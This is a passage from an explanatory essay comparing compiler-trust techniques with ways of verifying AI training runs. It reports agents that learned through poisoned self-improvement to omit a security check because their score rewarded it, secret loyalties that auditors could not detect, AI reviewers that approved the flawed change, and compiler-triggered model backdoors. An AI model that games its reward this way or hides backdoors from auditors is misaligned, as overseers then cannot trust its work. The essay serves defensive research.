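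In two of the systems, the agents learned to leave out a standard security check and kept doing so in new tasks that gave them no reason to. All 30 solutions the researchers collected from each of these agents had the flaw. Agents that had practised on clean tasks never produced it. The third system resisted the attack until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts.

The flaw often survived further practice. Roesner and Kohno continued training one contaminated agent from each of the three systems on clean tasks, and all three kept the flaw. Practice on a general set of security tasks did not remove it either. Tasks written to target the flaw removed it completely from one agent and partly from the other two, but a defender can write such tasks only after identifying the flaw.

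This attack is less reliable than Thompson's. Its success depends on the model and on how the agent improves itself, and several other flaws the researchers tried did not take hold. It was also less well hidden, because the bad habit was written in the agent's own instructions or tools, where a reviewer or an ordinary security scanner could have found it. Thompson's backdoor survived because the corrupt compiler put it back at every rebuild, while the agents kept their bad habit because nothing in their later practice penalised it.

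### Chlipala's test problem

Adam Chlipala, who works on compiler verification, suggests studying self-improvement first in a field where people can define safety exactly. He proposes building a verified compiler that repeatedly compiles itself and gets better each time. Let s be the compiler's source and e₀ its first executable. The argument that every later version is correct goes by induction:

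1. People prove that s describes a correct compiler and that e₀ implements it.
2. Suppose some version eₙ is a correct compiler. Then the next version, eₙ₊₁ = eₙ(s), behaves as s specifies.
3. Since s specifies a correct compiler, eₙ₊₁ is also correct.

CakeML's developers took the same step, and any change to its source also needs a new proof. But CakeML gains nothing from compiling itself again. Chlipala wants a compiler that searches a huge number of possible translations in parallel, so that a faster version can search further and find an even faster one. He chose compilers partly because they matter to AI. Compilers such as XLA and Triton produce the code that AI models run on, so better ones reduce the hardware companies need, and a bug in one could make a model misbehave.

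He gives two warnings about what a correctness proof can miss. One is that a program can leak secrets through choices the specification leaves open. Suppose an email server must show an employee all of his messages but may list them in any order. A malicious server could choose the order based on what is in his boss's inbox. Every list would be correct, but the order would reveal a secret. Compilers have far more such freedom, because a program has many correct translations. A compiler that serves several customers could leak one customer's confidential source code through the choices it makes when compiling another's code.

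He also warns about *side channels*, which are indirect ways for information to leak. Even if the server always lists messages in the same order, it might take longer when the boss's inbox is full. Fixing the total time is not enough, because another program on the same machine might detect when the server writes to memory. A proof about outputs does not rule out these leaks unless the specification covers them.

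A compiler needs free choices to find improvements, so designers can't forbid them all. Chlipala's partial solution is to define a set of acceptable behaviours, each fixed in every detail that matters, and let the system pick one without using any secret information. The system can then surprise its designers only by which of those behaviours it picks.

### What model builders have in place of a specification

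The methods for checking compilers rely on five things, which exist to very different degrees for AI models.

| For a compiler | Counterpart for a model | How far it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | A definition of safe behaviour | Only for narrow properties |
| Readable source | Training data, training code and settings | Often secret, and too large to read |
| Deterministic build | A training run that others can repeat bit for bit | For a fairly small model, at about five times the usual cost |
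| Independent builder | A second training system, or a helper model from another developer | Available, but not always independent |
| Equality test | Comparing two sets of weights | Useful only if both runs had the same inputs |

Chlipala's induction works because "correct" has the same precise meaning for every version. Nobody has a comparable definition of a safe model, which is why Kumar and Fallenstein thought it premature to attempt proofs about real AI systems. Chlipala leaves open whether deep learning models will ever fit a good definition. He suggests that people might instead design intelligent systems that are easier to specify.

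Developers mostly use test scores instead. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the score rewarded leaving out the security check, and the agents did so. A compiler that met its specification as closely as these agents followed their score would be a success.

One part of model building, the training step, has an exact specification. Each step calculates new weights from the current weights and a batch of data. Someone can check whether a developer did this calculation correctly even without a definition of safety.

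### Source that nobody can read

Outsiders cannot see the training data or code of the most capable models. Many other developers publish the weights but not the data, which is like distributing an executable without its source. A few projects publish everything.

Even then, there is too much data to read. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 2,000 years to read them all. Programs can search the data for known problems, but that is closer to a virus scan than to a review of source code.

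Reading the training data might not be enough in any case. Researchers have found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data in which the trait does not appear, even after someone filters the data. Inspecting the content of such data doesn't show what a model will learn from it, whereas the rules of C define what each line of source code does.

After a match in DDC, reviewers can rely on the compiler's source. If a model's weights matched its data and code just as exactly, reviewers would still have no text they could read to learn how the model behaves, so they would need to test the model or study the weights.

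### Why two honest training runs differ

Suppose two teams train a model from the same data with the same code. They will usually get slightly different weights, even if both are honest and make no mistakes. Computers round most of the numbers they calculate with, so the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

- (1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time.
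- 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010.

Real computers keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums, and chips split them up in different ways to work faster. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small rounding difference carries forward.

Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips produce different "random" numbers from the same starting value. Changing the number of machines can also change the order in which data reaches the model.

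Most AI software has a deterministic mode, but it makes a run repeatable only on the same machine in the same environment. Someone who repeats the run on a different chip still can't tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from data the developer did not disclose.

The *OPEN-1B* team removed these differences. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds the multiplication and addition separately, and treats very small numbers as zero on all hardware because Apple's chips do. It calculates each random number from the starting value and the number's position in the sequence. As a result, ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips all produce identical bits.

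The model has 1.6 billion weights, and 48 NVIDIA chips took about a month to train it. Standard software on the same machines would have run about five times as fast. Much larger models already cost a great deal to train, so few developers are likely to use the slower software for a whole run unless it gets faster.

### Checking a training run

*OPEN-1B* publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's state for each training step and the full weights every 100 steps. An auditor with an ordinary computer can replay a single step, doing in sequence what the 48 chips used in training did in parallel, and compare the result bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one such computer is infeasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

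If every step passes, the declared code and data produced these weights. The check would expose a developer who secretly added data to create a backdoor, but not one who put the harmful data in the published collection. It also would not reveal a trait that came from an earlier model's contribution to that collection. Demski made a related objection to relying on a fixed meta-level, since knowing that the learning algorithm is unchanged does not show what it has produced.

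The replays also share a weakness with ordinary reproducible builds. They all use RepOps, a proprietary library from Gensyn, the company behind the project. If the library contained a fault that affected every kind of chip in the same way, the replays would reproduce it and still match. To check for this as DDC does, someone would have to write a second library that follows the same rounding rules.

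*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a check that takes much less computation. During training, a program running alongside the trainer records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. It signs the records in a chain, so that altering one later would break the chain. A random sample of steps is then replayed in full. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory needed.

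The protection depends on how many steps the trainer falsifies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker replays 1% of all steps. A trainer who cheats in 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every replay, while one who cheats in a single step has a 99% chance. The second case matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few pieces of data can be enough to create a backdoor. The checker can replay more steps, but that takes more computation.

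The fast form of Liu and Sharma's method also depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the signing program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines. They protect it by making the program's code very hard to analyse, which is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof. They can also use a cryptographic proof for this part, but it is slower.

Other researchers have tried to prove every training step cryptographically. *Zero-knowledge proofs* let someone confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private data behind it. Liu and Sharma report that one such system takes up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights, which is too slow for large models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies these proofs to fine-tuning, a smaller job in which developers train an existing model further on new data. If nobody has kept training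 records, investigators can compare models' behaviour to guess which one came from which, but this gives only statistical evidence.

### What DDC for models would compare

DDC works because both routes compile the same source, so they should end in the same file.

Now suppose a suspect model w₁ has written part of the training data for w₂. A tester asks a model from another developer, v₁, to write that part instead, and trains a second model on the result. The comparison would be between:

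- the developer's: T(c₂, data written with w₁)
- the tester's: T(c₂, data written with v₁)

These won't match, even if both helpers are harmless. Two honest models asked for a thousand practice problems will write different ones, because nothing specifies the exact text. The trained models will then have different weights, and the tester will have learned nothing about w₁.

The tester could instead keep the data that w₁ wrote and repeat only the training, on a system with independently written software. If both systems follow the same rounding rules, the weights should match exactly. This is a true counterpart of DDC, but it tests the training system, not the helper. Anything harmful in the data reaches both results, just as a backdoor in the parent's source does in Wheeler's "pop-up" attack.

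A tester with w₁'s weights could have it regenerate the data from the same starting value. A match would show that nobody had altered the data afterwards, but a secretly loyal model would write the same harmful data both times.

The remaining option is to compare how the two finished models behave. Models without hidden behaviours also differ from each other, so the tester must decide which differences are suspicious, and a hidden behaviour may appear only in situations that nobody thinks to test. In 2026 Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger gave small models narrow secret loyalties to see whether auditors could find them. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only observe the models' answers could not distinguish these models from ordinary ones.

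Independent models may be more useful for checking code, which people can also test and read. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) compares a code-writing model with Thompson's compiler and proposes having several models validate the code. The model is harder to inspect than the compiler, because an analyst can trace a backdoor through machine code one instruction at a time but not through weights.

The value of several reviewers depends on whether they fail independently. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes to its code, much of which Claude wrote. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is good evidence that the reviewer finds ordinary mistakes, but it could miss problems caused by a flaw it shares with the model that wrote the code.

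In one of Roesner and Kohno's systems, a committee of three AI reviewers approved the change that removed the security check. The reviewers had different instructions but used the same model. When the researchers added a reviewer that checked only security, it also approved the change at first, then objected in the next round. Using models from different companies would be better, though they may have been trained on much of the same public text.

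### Where the compiler methods apply directly

A company building a model also relies on much ordinary software, which people can check in the usual ways. They can read the training code's source, rebuild it, test its compilers with DDC, or bootstrap its tools from a small seed. These checks work whether a person or a model wrote the code. Much work remains, because training code often depends on Python packages, and most of those that Dietrich and colleagues rebuilt did not match the published files.

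Proof checkers are another good case, because people do not need to trust a model if they can check its proofs. They can verify the checker, as Candle's developers did, or run several checkers. People have used AI to help find faults in Lean, which shows why this work is worth doing before models submit proofs in large numbers.

A company can record the fingerprint of the weights file it audited and confirm that the deployed file has the same one. This prevents the swap that worries Forethought, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

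Deep-learning compilers, which turn a trained model into fast code for a particular chip, are a harder case. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack in which a model behaves normally before compilation and has a working backdoor afterwards. In tests on six models, three compilers and two hardware set-ups, the backdoor worked every time and the models otherwise behaved as before. The researchers also examined 100 real-world models and found that compilation already created triggers of this kind in 31 of them.

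An attacker can prepare a model so that the tiny rounding differences introduced by normal compilation change its behaviour, without tampering with the compiler. Diverse double-compiling would not reveal this, because each compiler matches its source. Auditors can reduce the risk by testing the compiled model that people will use, as well as the original.

This is an example of the freedom Chlipala warns about. Deep-learning compilers may rearrange calculations to make them faster, assuming that slightly different answers are equally acceptable. A proof of correctness that allowed any small difference would also allow this attack. The specification could rule out the attack by requiring answers to match bit for bit before and after compilation, as *OPEN-1B*'s software does across different chips. But the compiler could then no longer use some of the rearrangements that make its code fast.
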